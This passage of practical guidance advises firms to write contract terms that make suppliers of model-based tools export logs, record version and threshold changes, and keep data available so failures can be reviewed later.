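The most useful fields are often stored on the supplier's computers. The firm can lose six years of outputs within hours if the supplier closes the firm's account when the contract ends, or if the supplier goes bankrupt. A contractual right to "reasonable access" is not much help if nobody is left to provide it.

The firm should therefore receive its own copy regularly. For the example portfolio, the contract could require the supplier to:

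- export the full log every month in a format that ordinary software can open, with an explanation of each field
- give notice of every change to the model or threshold, and record the date
- keep old versions for at least two years and rerun them on request after a serious failure
- preserve data within one working day of hearing about an accident
- allow the client's or insurer's expert to examine the records under a confidentiality agreement
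- keep the account readable for 90 days after the contract ends, then delete the firm's data and confirm it in writing.

Suppliers will probably resist the term on keeping old versions, because storage costs money and a large LLM provider may retire a model that the supplier doesn't own. In that case the firm can ask for the stored inputs and complete outputs, so an expert can at least see what the tool received and produced. Suppliers may also object that the log reveals trade secrets, but a version number, a threshold and a score reveal very little about how a model works.

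The firm should test the export during the first month of the contract. It can pick one warning and one "no warning" output, give the files to someone who has never used the tool, and ask them to work out what happened. If they can't, the firm still has time to get the missing fields added.
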